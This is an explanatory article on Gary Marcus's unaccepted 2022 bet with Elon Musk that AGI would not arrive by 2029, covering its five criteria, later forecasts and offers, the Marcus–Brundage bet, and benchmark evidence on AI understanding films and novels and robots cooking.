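# Gary Marcus's bet offer to Elon Musk on artificial general intelligence by 2029

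## The offer of May and June 2022

On 31 May 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive by 2029. The day before, Musk had written on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus named five tasks that he expected AI to fail at in 2029, including following the story of a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. He proposed that Musk would win if AI could do three of the five. Within days other people had pledged enough to raise the stake to $500,000, but Musk never replied.

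Musk heads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He co-founded the AI company OpenAI and left it in 2018 (Fortune, 2024). Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. He has long criticized the field's reliance on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at the same university, helped Marcus draft the five tasks and co-wrote the book *Rebooting AI* with him.

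AGI means, roughly, AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, as opposed to a program that only plays chess or only predicts how proteins fold. People agree on this rough meaning but disagree about what would show that AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the example of a 2023 dispute over whether an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI, in which the parties largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted. Forecast dates also depend on the wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite an expert survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Two people who bet on "AGI by 2029" without defining AGI could each claim to have won. Sarma and colleagues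 also find that much disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition, and a bet can settle that disagreement if the bettors write the definition down first.

### Musk's tweet and Marcus's case against 2029

Musk made his prediction in a tweet to Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter. The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) reproduces it in full. Musk called 2029 a pivotal year, wrote "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then", and hoped for people on Mars as well, but he gave no argument for the date.

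The next day, Marcus's *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* gave four arguments against Musk's prediction and then proposed terms for a bet. Marcus began with Musk's record on predicting dates. In 2015 Musk had said that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and by Marcus's account he had said much the same every year since. Fortune later listed other delays: Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late, and SpaceX's first flight to Mars moved from 2024 to 2029. This record is a good reason to discount Musk's word about a date, though it has no bearing on how near AGI is. Musk had given no argument for his prediction, so Marcus had little else to answer.

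The rest of the letter concerns the technology. Marcus argued that the learning systems of the day did well with plenty of data and badly with little, and that the world produces an endless variety of rare situations. Engineers call this the long tail. It makes AI problems look easier than they are, because demonstrations usually show the common case. A driverless car that drives well in clear weather in Palo Alto may struggle in snow. A few weeks before the letter, a Tesla that its owner had "summoned" by remote control had run into a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport. People cope with such unusual situations because they can reason from incomplete information. Marcus thought that nobody yet had a robust solution and that the field would have to move past its heavy dependence on deep learning to find one, though he did not call the problem unsolvable.

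He then argued, quoting the psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl, that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, so that seeing a color has little in common with planning a vacation. Deep learning recognized objects well but was much weaker at planning and understanding language, and Marcus wrote that his pie chart illustrating this had scarcely changed in about five years. If each ability needs its own technique, someone has to invent the missing techniques, combine them with the others and get the combined system out of the laboratory, and seven years might well be too short for that. He also warned that a household robot like Optimus, Tesla's planned humanoid, would need far more intelligence than a car, because every home is different, while engineers build roads in much the same way from one town to the next.

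His remaining argument was that nobody had an adequate method for building complex cognitive systems. When developers of driverless cars fix one fault, they create another. An ordinary programmer can think through what a program is doing and eliminate causes one by one, but deep learning systems are too opaque for that, so their developers can only collect more data, add layers and retrain. As evidence, Marcus cited the logbook Facebook's researchers had published of their troubles training OPT, a large language model.

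The arguments from breadth and from method both depend on the premise that general intelligence would need many separate tools which engineers must fit together. If one family of techniques could handle language, planning and programming, the seven-year estimate would look quite different. Marcus and the enthusiasts for deep learning disagreed on this point in 2022. He sensibly kept it out of the terms of the bet, which concern only what AI can do in 2029 and allow any method.

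### The five criteria and the three-of-five rule

For the purposes of the bet Marcus took AGI to be an intelligence, flexible and general, whose "resourcefulness and reliability" at least match those of humans. He conceded that the term was vague and that this suited neither side, so he put it into practical terms. He adapted the tests from a text that he and Davis had just written at the request of someone working with Metaculus, a website on which people forecast future events. He framed them as predictions of failure and arranged them from the easiest for most humans to those that demand a high degree of expertise. In 2029, he predicted, AI would still be unable to do the following:

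1. The film criterion: watch a movie and "tell you accurately what is going on", including who the characters are and what conflicts and motives they have. Marcus had proposed a challenge of this kind in *The New Yorker* in 2014.
2. The novel criterion: read a novel and "reliably answer questions" about its plot, its characters and their motives, in a way that goes beyond the literal text.
3. The kitchen criterion: work as "a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". This extends a test that the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee.
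4. The code criterion: "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines", starting from a description in ordinary language or from exchanges with a user who is not an expert. Gluing together code from existing libraries does not count.
5. The proof criterion: take "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature", which mathematicians write in ordinary prose, and turn them into a symbolic form that a computer can check. The usual name for this work is formalization, and the programs that do the checking are proof assistants.

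The novel and code criteria require a system to succeed "reliably", so one lucky run that makes a good video would not be enough. The kitchen and proof criteria use the word "arbitrary", so a robot trained in only one kitchen would fail, as would a program that handles only one branch of mathematics. The film criterion uses neither word but requires accuracy. The ban on glued-together libraries stops a system from reaching 10,000 lines with other people's work. Most large programs use some libraries, though, and Marcus did not say how much borrowed code would be too much.

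Marcus also did not give an error rate, a number of films or proofs, or a judge. He asked Musk to get in touch so that they could agree on the ground rules. Musk did not, and Marcus (2026) reports in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk did not respond to two later offers either. The 2022 bet therefore never had full resolution criteria, the written rules that settle a wager or a forecasting question.

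Musk would win if he "or anyone else" beat at least three of the five predictions in 2029; otherwise Marcus would win. Marcus reasoned that success at only one or two tasks would not justify the word "general" in artificial general intelligence. The rule also meant that Musk could win with two of the five tasks still beyond any machine. In June 2024, Marcus added the condition that a single system must meet all three criteria.

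### Backers, a host and first reactions

Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) published the challenge in *Fortune* magazine on 3 June, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Vivek Wadhwa, who writes on technology and business, had matched Marcus's $100,000. VentureBeat (2022) reported that several more people then offered on Twitter to match it, which brought the total to $500,000. Wadhwa is the only backer besides Marcus whose name is public. In an update to his letter on 7 June, Marcus called him "first among several" and did not name the others. Wadhwa wrote in a column for Duke CE, an executive-education company, that the bet was even money, meaning that Musk would have risked as much as he stood to win.

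Wadhwa and Marcus called the sum "chump change" for perhaps the richest person in the world. They wanted a public figure who talks up AI's near future to stand by his claims. Since Musk would not notice losing the money, the bet could only put pressure on him through embarrassment, if at all. They accused him of misleading the public about how far the field still had to go, and suggested that such talk might serve Tesla by drawing attention away from the faults of its self-driving software. Marcus also told VentureBeat that statements like Musk's sped up a rush of money into current techniques when researchers needed to step back and face the hard problems.

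The bet also needed a neutral host. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, suggested Long Bets, a website for public wagers on the future that sends the money to good causes. Kevin Kelly, who co-founded both the site and the Long Now Foundation behind it, promised Marcus all the help he needed and offered to host the bet beside an older one with the same deadline. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of that older bet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to pass for a human in conversation, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that none will. The winner chooses the charity that receives the money. Kelly's offer came to nothing because Marcus's bet had no second party.

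Two people who had helped name AGI responded favorably. Ben Goertzel, who had worked toward it for decades, tweeted that the tests would signify real progress, according to Wadhwa and Marcus. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, told Marcus that he was happy with his definition, though his approval covered only the definition. The following year, Legg described AGI as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and thought it was not far off. Marcus objected that this was a much lower bar than the one Legg had accepted in 2022.

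### Whether the tests ask too much

Legg had remarked that some people now set the bar for AGI so high that most humans would not pass it. Others had already said this of the bet. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander discussed the terms on Astral Codex Ten, and one of his readers called the criteria "insane", guessing that fewer than half of all people could meet even three. Other commenters there objected to individual criteria. They said that human programmers do not consistently write 10,000 lines without a bug, certainly not without testing, and that most people cannot formalize any proof, let alone an arbitrary one. They added that some published proofs skip key steps or contain errors that the formalizer would have to repair.

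The kitchen criterion drew a separate complaint that an AI as clever as any human could fail it for lack of good hands. Cars are standard products with very few controls, and they existed long before anyone tried to automate them. A robot cook needs a body that has yet to be invented, with hands that can chop and pour, and it has to keep track of things that deform, run or fall into pieces.

Marcus had said from the start that the tests ran from ordinary ability to expert ability, and an AI had to pass only three for Musk to win. In 2023 he said that ordinary untrained people could do three of the tasks but not the other two. Wadhwa thought that most readers of his column could manage three without much thought. On this view, an AI with the range of a capable adult would win the bet for Musk by following films, understanding novels and cooking dinner.

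Of the ten ways to pick three criteria out of five, only film, novel and kitchen avoids expert work, and it requires a robot. An AI without a body has to choose its three from film, novel, code and proof, so it must do at least one of code and proof. For a purely digital system, then, the bet did demand something that most people cannot do. Marcus told The Next Web that general-purpose robots faced dozens of incredibly hard problems, including the control of physical motion, and that he did not expect them this decade. Three years later he co-authored *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which measures AI against the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult and deliberately excludes motor skills, in order to test the mind and not its actuators. An AI could therefore meet that definition and still fail the kitchen criterion because of poor motor skills.

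Marcus defended the expert tasks in 2023, writing that people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, because they expect it to be right every time. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten had made a similar case for the proof criterion the year before, comparing formalization to multiplying ten-digit numbers, which is laborious for humans but should suit a machine. The comparison fits proofs better than programs, because a proof assistant can accept or reject each step, while nothing can settle whether a program is "bug-free" until someone specifies exactly what it should do. Another commenter suspected that the specification for a program of this size might itself run to 10,000 lines.

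## Later offers, forecasts and changed terms, 2022 to 2026

Musk did not respond to the offer, but other people soon began forecasting who would have won the bet. In June 2022 Matthew Barnett posted the five criteria as questions on Metaculus. The same month Scott Alexander discussed the forecasts on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, and judged that Musk would probably win if he agreed to bet. He added that anyone else with a spare $500,000 could expect to make some money by taking Musk's place.

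### The odds on Metaculus

Forecasters on Metaculus give probabilities without staking money, and the site combines them into one community figure. In December 2024 *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions* had 402 forecasters and stood at 99%. The matching question on films also stood at 99%. Forecasters thought a robot cook was much less likely. Barnett's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* stood at 27% in October 2024 and 26% in December, when Metaculus showed a spread of opinion from 12% to 54%.

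The odds on the two expert tasks have risen since. Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to take arbitrary proofs* reached 95.8% in August 2026. The code question had reached 95% by November 2025, when it was listed beside LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write* (2023), a question about longer programs. The newest figure for the cooking task comes from Manifold, a site where people trade on forecasts with play money. *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, a small market there that copies the Metaculus result, was at 24% in September 2025.

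| Criterion | Late 2024 | Newest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 99% | 99% (December 2024) |
| Novel | 99% | 99% (January 2025) |
| Kitchen | 26% | 24% (September 2025, Manifold) |
| Code | 88% | 95% (November 2025) |
| Proof | 90% | 95.8% (August 2026) |
| At least three of the five | 96% | 96% (January 2025) |

The figure for three of the five is a little lower than the separate odds imply. If the five outcomes are independent, meaning that success at one task doesn't change the chance of success at another, the late 2024 figures give AI a 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.0%, chance of meeting both the film and the novel criteria. It then needs only one more, and the chance of missing all three of the others is 0.74 × 0.12 × 0.10, or 0.9%. Multiplying 98.0% by the remaining 99.1% gives 97.1%. AI can also meet just one of the film and novel criteria and at least two of the other three, which adds 1.7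 points and brings the total to 98.8%.

The outcomes are probably linked. A slowdown in AI research would hurt both programming and mathematics, and a judge who read "reliably" strictly for novels would presumably read it strictly for programs too. If the links were so strong that AI never met a criterion without also meeting every likelier one, it would meet at least three exactly when it met the third likeliest, the proof criterion, and the chance would be 90%. The forecasters' 96% lies between the two extremes. Inattention may also partly explain their figure, which stayed at 96% from October to December 2024 while the odds on proofs rose from 83% to 90%.

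The kitchen criterion hardly affects the result. If AI had to meet three of the other four criteria, none of which needs a robot, the odds would still be 98.4%, treating the criteria as independent. On these forecasters' numbers, the complaint that the bet required a dexterous robot is therefore a weak objection to the bet as a whole.

They expected general intelligence a little later. In October 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was November 2030, ten months after the end of 2029. Together, the two forecasts suggest that Musk could well win the bet before AI is general in the sense the forecasters had in mind.

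Wadhwa had called the bet even money. At those odds, someone who believed the 96% forecast and staked $500,000 would have expected to gain $460,000 on average. But the forecasters were predicting how Metaculus would resolve the question under its own criteria, which Marcus had not agreed to. The creator of the Manifold market *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* told traders that the judgment would be "by me, not Gary Marcus".

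### What "in 2029" means

Each of Marcus's predictions begins "In 2029, AI will not be able to". This could refer to AI on 1 January 2029 or to the whole year through 31 December. The surrounding language does not make this much clearer. Wadhwa and Marcus reported Musk's forecast as AGI "by 2029", which many people would take to mean before the year begins, and Marcus has also used "by 2029" for his own prediction.

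The forecasting sites chose the end of 2029 as the deadline rather than the start, which gives Musk's side up to twelve more months. The creator of the code market on Manifold called the wording ambiguous and chose the end of the year, and Manifold's *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel* carries the same note. Barnett's kitchen question also runs until 1 January 2030. This is the better reading of the letter, because Marcus offered to pay if anyone beat three of the predictions "in 2029", so a robot that first cooked a proper dinner that October would be in time.

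### The single-system condition

In June 2024 Marcus specified, in a note added to the two-year-old letter, that Musk would win only if AI met three criteria "with a single system", because three separate systems "would obviously not count as general". That month Ray Kurzweil wrote to Marcus that he still expected AI to be able, by 2029, to perform any cognitive task an educated human can. Marcus (2024) published the message, stood by his own prediction and referred readers back to the criteria.

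Under the 2022 wording, a chatbot that understood novels, a separate program that formalized proofs and a robot cook from a third company could together have won the bet for Musk. The note requires a single system to meet three criteria. This condition can only lower Musk's chances, since any system that meets it would also have won under the old wording. How far it lowers them depends on what counts as one system. A general-purpose model that watches films, reads novels and writes programs would clearly count. It is less clear whether a model that sends its proofs to a proof assistant for checking would count, or two models from the same company, one used in the laboratory and the other sold.

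In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model produced the proof and that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then formalized and verified it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) cites the episode as a warning against crediting one system with the work of several.

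Marcus called his note a clarification, and the original letter gives him some support. Both his definition of AGI and his reason for the three-of-five rule depend on the word "general". Three separate narrow programs would not be general, so a reader who kept the purpose of the bet in mind would probably have assumed from the start that it required a single system.

On the other hand, Marcus had introduced the five tasks because "AGI" was too vague to bet on. Someone who accepts a practical test in place of a vague word is entitled to the test as written, and Marcus had written that he would lose if Musk "or anyone else" beat three of the predictions. The subject of each prediction is "AI", which most people would read as the whole field. The Metaculus forecasters seem to have had that wording in front of them. The title of the combined question refers to more than two of Marcus's "proposed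 AI achievements" happening before 2030, without specifying that one system must accomplish them, so its 96% is not a reliable estimate of the odds under the 2024 condition.

The note is best treated as a new term that fits the old purpose. Adding it wronged nobody, because Musk had not accepted the bet and Marcus had left the ground rules for the two of them to settle. But if Musk had signed in 2022, he could fairly have refused the new term.

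### Two offers of a million dollars

In April 2024 Musk made a bolder prediction than the one about 2029. In a live audio broadcast on X (formerly Twitter), he guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", meaning the end of 2025. He also thought that in about five years the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed that of all humans.

This time Musk gave a reason. He said the computing hardware dedicated to AI was growing at least tenfold every year, and perhaps tenfold every six to nine months, in addition to many software breakthroughs. If the hardware grew tenfold every nine to twelve months, it would have grown roughly fifty to two hundred times by the end of 2025. But Musk did not say how much more intelligent a hundredfold increase in hardware would make AI, or why there would be enough hardware to surpass the smartest human in 2025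 rather than 2028.

Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million against the 2025 date. The investor Damion Hankejh then offered to raise the bet to $10 million, as Marcus recounted the next day in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Marcus did not offer a bet on the five-year forecast because he could not tell what "sentient compute" meant.

Musk did not answer, and his staff did not reply when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the bet. Marcus admitted a few days later that in Musk's place he would not have taken it. He understood Musk to mean that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do. Marcus and Hankejh would therefore win if AI failed at just one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do, whereas in the 2022 bet Musk could have won even if AI failed at two of the five tasks.

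Marcus listed fourteen things he doubted AI would do by the end of 2025. Seven of them, such as babysitting and riding a mountain bike through a forest, need a body, so AI's failure to do them would not have counted against a claim about intellectual work. The other seven were fair examples, such as learning a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records Musk's prediction as missed.

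On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote on X that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn’t require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Marcus offered another $1 million and again got no reply. He complained that Musk had merely moved the date of his old prediction from 2025 to 2027. That is mostly accurate, although the new version explicitly excludes physical work, so a robot's failure at a physical task would not refute it. If Musk is right, AI will meet the film, novel, code and proof criteria two years before the 2022 bet would have ended.

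### The bet that Miles Brundage accepted

Marcus did make a bet, on different terms, with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years there, most recently as its senior adviser for AGI readiness. They announced the bet, which covers ten tasks, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

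Four of the tasks come from the 2022 letter: films, novels, code and proofs. The film task has grown, since the AI must now also know when to laugh and summarize the plot without spoilers or invented events. The two men left out the kitchen, along with everything else that needs a body, because they did not want the result to hang on unpredictable advances in hardware and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. The other six tasks follow Marcus's list of April 2024:

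- write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality, with no hallucinations (false statements that the AI has made up);
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write Pulitzer-caliber books;
- write Oscar-caliber screenplays;
- make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel caliber.

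For the last three, the AI must work with little or no human involvement.

The terms settle several points that the 2022 offer left open. A panel of judges acceptable to both men decides the result and may take months to do so. The deadline is unambiguous. The rule on separate systems is looser than the single-system condition. Ten completely separate systems would not qualify, but developers may tailor a system to a task if the cost is reasonable. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. The judges are also meant to consider whether a task is technically feasible at that cost, so that AI does not lose a point merely because no company expected to profit from trying.

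Eight out of ten is still a much harder target than three out of five. Marcus wins if AI fails at any three tasks, so failing at the books, the screenplays and the scientific discoveries would be enough. An AI that did the other seven would still need to rank among the best human writers or scientists. A reader commented under the announcement that these three tasks verged on superintelligence and that Marcus had probably got a good deal.

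Forecasters thought so too. In January 2025, they gave Marcus an 83% chance and Brundage 17% on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, when the three-of-five question stood at 96% for AI. The extra tasks explain much of that gap, and its deadline being two years earlier probably explains some of the rest.

At ten-to-one odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to pay on average. The two men said the odds reflected Brundage's confidence and did not imply any doubt on Marcus's part. Both also promised to donate their sums whatever happens, so the winner gains only the right to choose where both sums go. Because so little is at stake, the odds are weak evidence of what either man believes.

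### Marcus's verdict in September 2026

On 2 September 2026, with sixteen months left, Marcus wrote that the number of the ten tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He did not go through them one by one. He said that machines still made things up, which is relevant to the tasks involving films, biographies and legal briefs, and that the best human writers could still produce prize-worthy novels.

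OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra soon afterwards. In a first reaction, Marcus called the model impressive and probably a genuine advance. He hoped to see whether it could make progress on the ten tasks, and repeated that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of them. The Physics Forums member gleem discussed this reaction with other members in the thread *On Progress Toward AGI*.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had already said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither man named a definition or a test, so their statements don't show whether the 2022 criteria in particular had been met. Marcus answered Huang by citing the ten tasks, which are a harder test than the five he had offered Musk.

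His count of zero deserves some caution, since he is a party to the bet and the judges have yet to rule. He was also counting successes he knew of, while the agreed test is whether a task is feasible at modest cost. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which an AI must explore unfamiliar interactive environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. The benchmark is similar to the video game task, although success in purpose-built puzzles does not guarantee success in almost any new game. The proposed Navier–Stokes proof, which still faced independent scrutiny that month, could also satisfy the scientific discovery task if it holds up and the judges accept mathematics and find that people had little part in it.

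If Marcus's count is right and AI could do none of the ten tasks in September 2026, it also could not yet meet the older bet's novel, code or proof criteria, which the newer list repeated with little change. It would remain unclear whether AI could meet the older film criterion, because the newer film task is harder. Yet almost two years earlier, forecasters had put the probability of AI meeting the novel and film criteria at 99%.

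## Films, novels and kitchens: the evidence up to December 2026

AI can now answer many questions about films and novels, but whether it meets those two criteria depends largely on how many mistakes a judge would allow. It is much further from meeting the kitchen criterion. The best robots still often fail at simpler housework in unfamiliar homes. A humanoid robot cooked a whole burger in November 2026, but a person was guiding it remotely.

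### Films

The film criterion goes back to 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of the judges in a Turing test competition, largely by dodging questions. When one questioner asked how many legs an ant has, the program replied, "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" In a radio interview carried by WKNO FM (2014), Marcus called the contest "kind of a gullibility test". He proposed instead that a machine watch a television program or a YouTube video and answer questions about it.

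Marcus set out this "comprehension challenge" in *The New Yorker*, and later described it in *Scientific American* as "a Turing Test for the twenty-first century". One of his sample questions was why Walter White, the chemistry teacher who becomes a drug maker in *Breaking Bad*, considered having his partner Jesse killed. A system can't pass by joking or changing the subject, because the question has an answer, and finding it requires a viewer to keep track of what each character knows and wants over many scenes.

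In 2022, DeepMind's Flamingo, announced a month before Marcus's letter, could answer questions about short clips but not about a whole film. Newer models can take in much more, though they don't watch continuously as a person does. Software typically picks out still frames, often about one per second, which cuts the 172,800 frames of a two-hour film to 7,200. The model therefore misses a quick glance that falls between two sampled frames. It receives the sound as audio or as a written transcript.

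A model can often answer questions about a film without using the pictures. In 2025 readers of Astral Codex Ten argued that any leading model should be able to answer Marcus's questions from a transcript. One pointed out that a model trained on Reddit posts could probably repeat a fan's explanation of Walter White's behavior, so a fair test would need an unpublished script. That reader also expected a model working from the script to miss whatever the acting and camera work convey, such as Walter's quiet frustration. Marcus had recognized the problem of online explanations early on, and Vice's *Forget the Turing Test We Need a Turing Championship* quotes his suggestion of using "movies or books that haven't already been summarized on the web".

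Such shortcuts have a large effect. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) tested models on questions from video benchmarks without the videos and concluded that 30–50% of performance, or more, can come from clues in the language. A high score on an ordinary video benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model understood what it saw.

*How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) comes closer to Marcus's test. It uses more than 850 pairs of claims, written by hand, about the storylines of over 50 full films with open licenses. Each pair has one true claim and one plausible false one. People did substantially better than the 22 models tested, two of which were proprietary. Subtitles helped the models a good deal and synopses helped less, so a plot summary from the web may be a poorer substitute for the film than Marcus and his critics supposed.

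The models did especially badly when the relevant images were scattered through the whole film. Their results improved significantly when the researchers showed them only the images relevant to a claim. Much of the difficulty was therefore in finding the right images in two hours of film, a problem that better handling of long inputs might solve.

Following physical events on screen may be harder to fix. *Flat-Pack Bench* (2026) asks models how parts move and fit together over time in videos of people assembling furniture. People scored above 90% in every category of question. GPT-5 scored 37.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32.9%, against 26.7% for guessing. An open model, InternVL3, did slightly better at 41.0%. Picking out the relevant frames for each question did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the models' trouble here was not just finding the right scene. Few dramas depend on this kind of physical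 detail, but a heist film might depend on who slipped what into whose bag. GPT-5's score is a poor guide to what the newer GPT-6 Astra can do.

The 2022 letter requires an accurate account of the characters, their conflicts and their motives. It doesn't forbid systems from using the dialogue, which people rely on too. If a judge picked a new, dialogue-heavy drama and allowed a few mistakes, a leading model would probably pass.

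Marcus holds the challenge to a higher standard. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, he asked whether AI had solved it and answered "of course not". The 2014 version covers "any arbitrary" program, so a system would also have to follow *Flow*, an animated film without dialogue, or a thriller whose crucial event is a look between two people. If "accurately" means getting such films right consistently, the models tested in 2025 were clearly not good enough. Later models would have to show they can do this on new films that tell their stories mainly in pictures.

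### Novels

The leading language models of 2022 could read roughly 2,000 to 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, while a full-length novel often runs past 100,000. Anyone asking about a whole novel had to give the model the text in pieces or as a summary. By 2024 some models accepted a million tokens, so length alone no longer ruled out the test.

Marcus also wanted answers that go "beyond the literal text". A user commenting on Manifold's novel market posted a very short story that shows what this involves. Every morning a man walks past a psychiatric hospital and hears the patients behind the fence chanting "10, 10, 10". One day he looks through a hole in the fence, and someone pokes him in the eye with a stick. As he walks away, the patients are chanting "11, 11, 11".

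The story leaves out what the patients are counting. A reader has to notice that the number went up by one just after the man was poked, infer that ten people had looked through the hole before him, and conclude that the patients are counting the people they poke.

The free version of ChatGPT at the time missed this. According to its answer, the numbers were arbitrary and the man's cry had somehow changed the chant. Another user later posted an answer from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which correctly explained that the patients were counting their victims. This is progress, but the story is an old joke that circulates in many versions, and R1's training data may have included an explanation of it. The joke is also easier to follow than a novel, where the two chants might be 200 pages apart.

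Famous novels are even worse test material. A model can explain why Lady Macbeth washes her hands without having understood the play, because its training data contain centuries of commentary on it. The creator of the Manifold market therefore promised to use a novel that came out after the model's training, supply the full text and ask questions that don't require essay answers. The model couldn't then rely on memorized criticism of the novel, but the plot might still resemble many earlier ones, and a judge would still have to choose questions on which careful readers agree. One trader suggested asking who the protagonist of Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is, which would be a poor choice because critics have argued about the book's narrators for decades.

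NoCha, a benchmark that Marzena Karpinska and colleagues introduced in 2024, used mostly recent novels for this reason. People who had read the books wrote pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. A model scored only if it judged both claims correctly, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. GPT-4o, the best model then, got 55.8% of the pairs right, on a task that human readers found easy. The result shows how far AI had to go in 2024, but it is weak evidence of what AI can do now, two years and several generations of models later.

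Newer benchmarks cover more books and try to control for memory in other ways. *SagaScale* (2026) draws on 103 full-length novels, 77 in English and 26 in Chinese. An AI model writes the questions with the help of outside material, such as readers' summaries, that the tested models don't receive. The developers then try to filter out questions that are incorrect, unrealistic or answerable from memory. This filter makes it possible to use older books, but it is a weaker safeguard than using a new novel, because a model that hasn't memorized the answer to a question may still have memorized enough of the plot to make the book easier to follow.

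*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) introduces HAMLET, which arranges a book's key facts in a tree, from broad points down to details, and tests models at each level. It mainly measures whether a model recalls the book's contents and stays faithful to them. Marcus's test requires both, but they are not enough, since a model could recall every chant and stick in the hospital story without understanding what the patients were counting.

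The case that AI already meets the criterion is stronger for novels than for films, because a model receives every word of a novel but only a sample of a film's images. Today's best models can discuss a long book's plot and characters and infer what the author left unstated. On a lenient reading of "reliably", an occasional mistake would not disqualify them, just as it wouldn't disqualify a good human reader.

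On Marcus's stricter reading, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number. A person who has forgotten why a character left home will usually admit it, while a model may invent a quarrel. Marcus was still complaining about such inventions in September 2026. The number of questions matters too, because a model that answers 95% of questions correctly has only about an 8% chance of answering fifty without an error, if its errors are independent. Marcus never asked for a perfect score, but his definition of AGI does require reliability comparable to a human's. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of a current model and people who had just read the books, tested on dozens of novels newer than the model's training data.

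### Kitchens

Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a machine to find the kitchen in a house it has never seen, recognize the coffee maker, look through cupboards for coffee and a mug, and work out which button to press. Marcus's criterion covers cooking in general, so the robot must also deal with knives, hot fat and food that changes as it is handled. In 2022 robots were far from passing either test. Google's could fetch a drink or a sponge in an office kitchen on request.

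Barnett's question on Metaculus turns "a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" into something a judge could measure. Before 2030, a robot must publicly meet these conditions:

- It cooks in at least three kitchens that it did not see during training, though it may spend up to a week learning its way around each.
- It prepares at least twenty non-trivial dishes from an ordinary cookbook. Each needs three or more ingredients and more work than putting them on a plate and microwaving them.
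- It fails to produce the intended edible dish no more than 1% of the time.
- It takes no more than 130% of the time a professional cook would need.

The week of preparation makes this easier than Wozniak's test, and three kitchens are a small sample of "arbitrary" ones. But the permitted failure rate is strict. If a robot cooked each of the twenty dishes once and burned one, its failure rate would be 5%. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate was below 1%, it would have to cook about 300 dishes in a row without a failure, which many competent home cooks could not do.

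At the start of 2026 robots were far from meeting this standard. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an assessment of autonomous robots for the research institute Epoch AI, put cooking in the lowest of five categories, "early research stage". Robots had made an omelet and a peanut butter sandwich and cooked shrimp in a pan. Apart from specialized appliances, none had made pasta or a salad. Zippy, a pair of robot arms that professional chefs use to cook meat, relied on people to peel and cut the ingredients first. It worked at about 60% of human speed, which was fast enough for Rivière and Denain's purposes. At that speed it took about 167% of a person's time, well over Metaculus's limit.

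They also explained why cooking lags behind other housework. A robot that folds a towel badly can start again, but one that burns an onion can't undo the mistake. Kitchens also vary enormously, and the worst mistakes are dangerous. Even clearing up was only partly solved. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with cameras in its palms and touch sensors in its fingertips. Yet in the most complete dishwasher demonstration that Rivière and Denain found, Figure's robot handled plates and glasses but not forks and knives.

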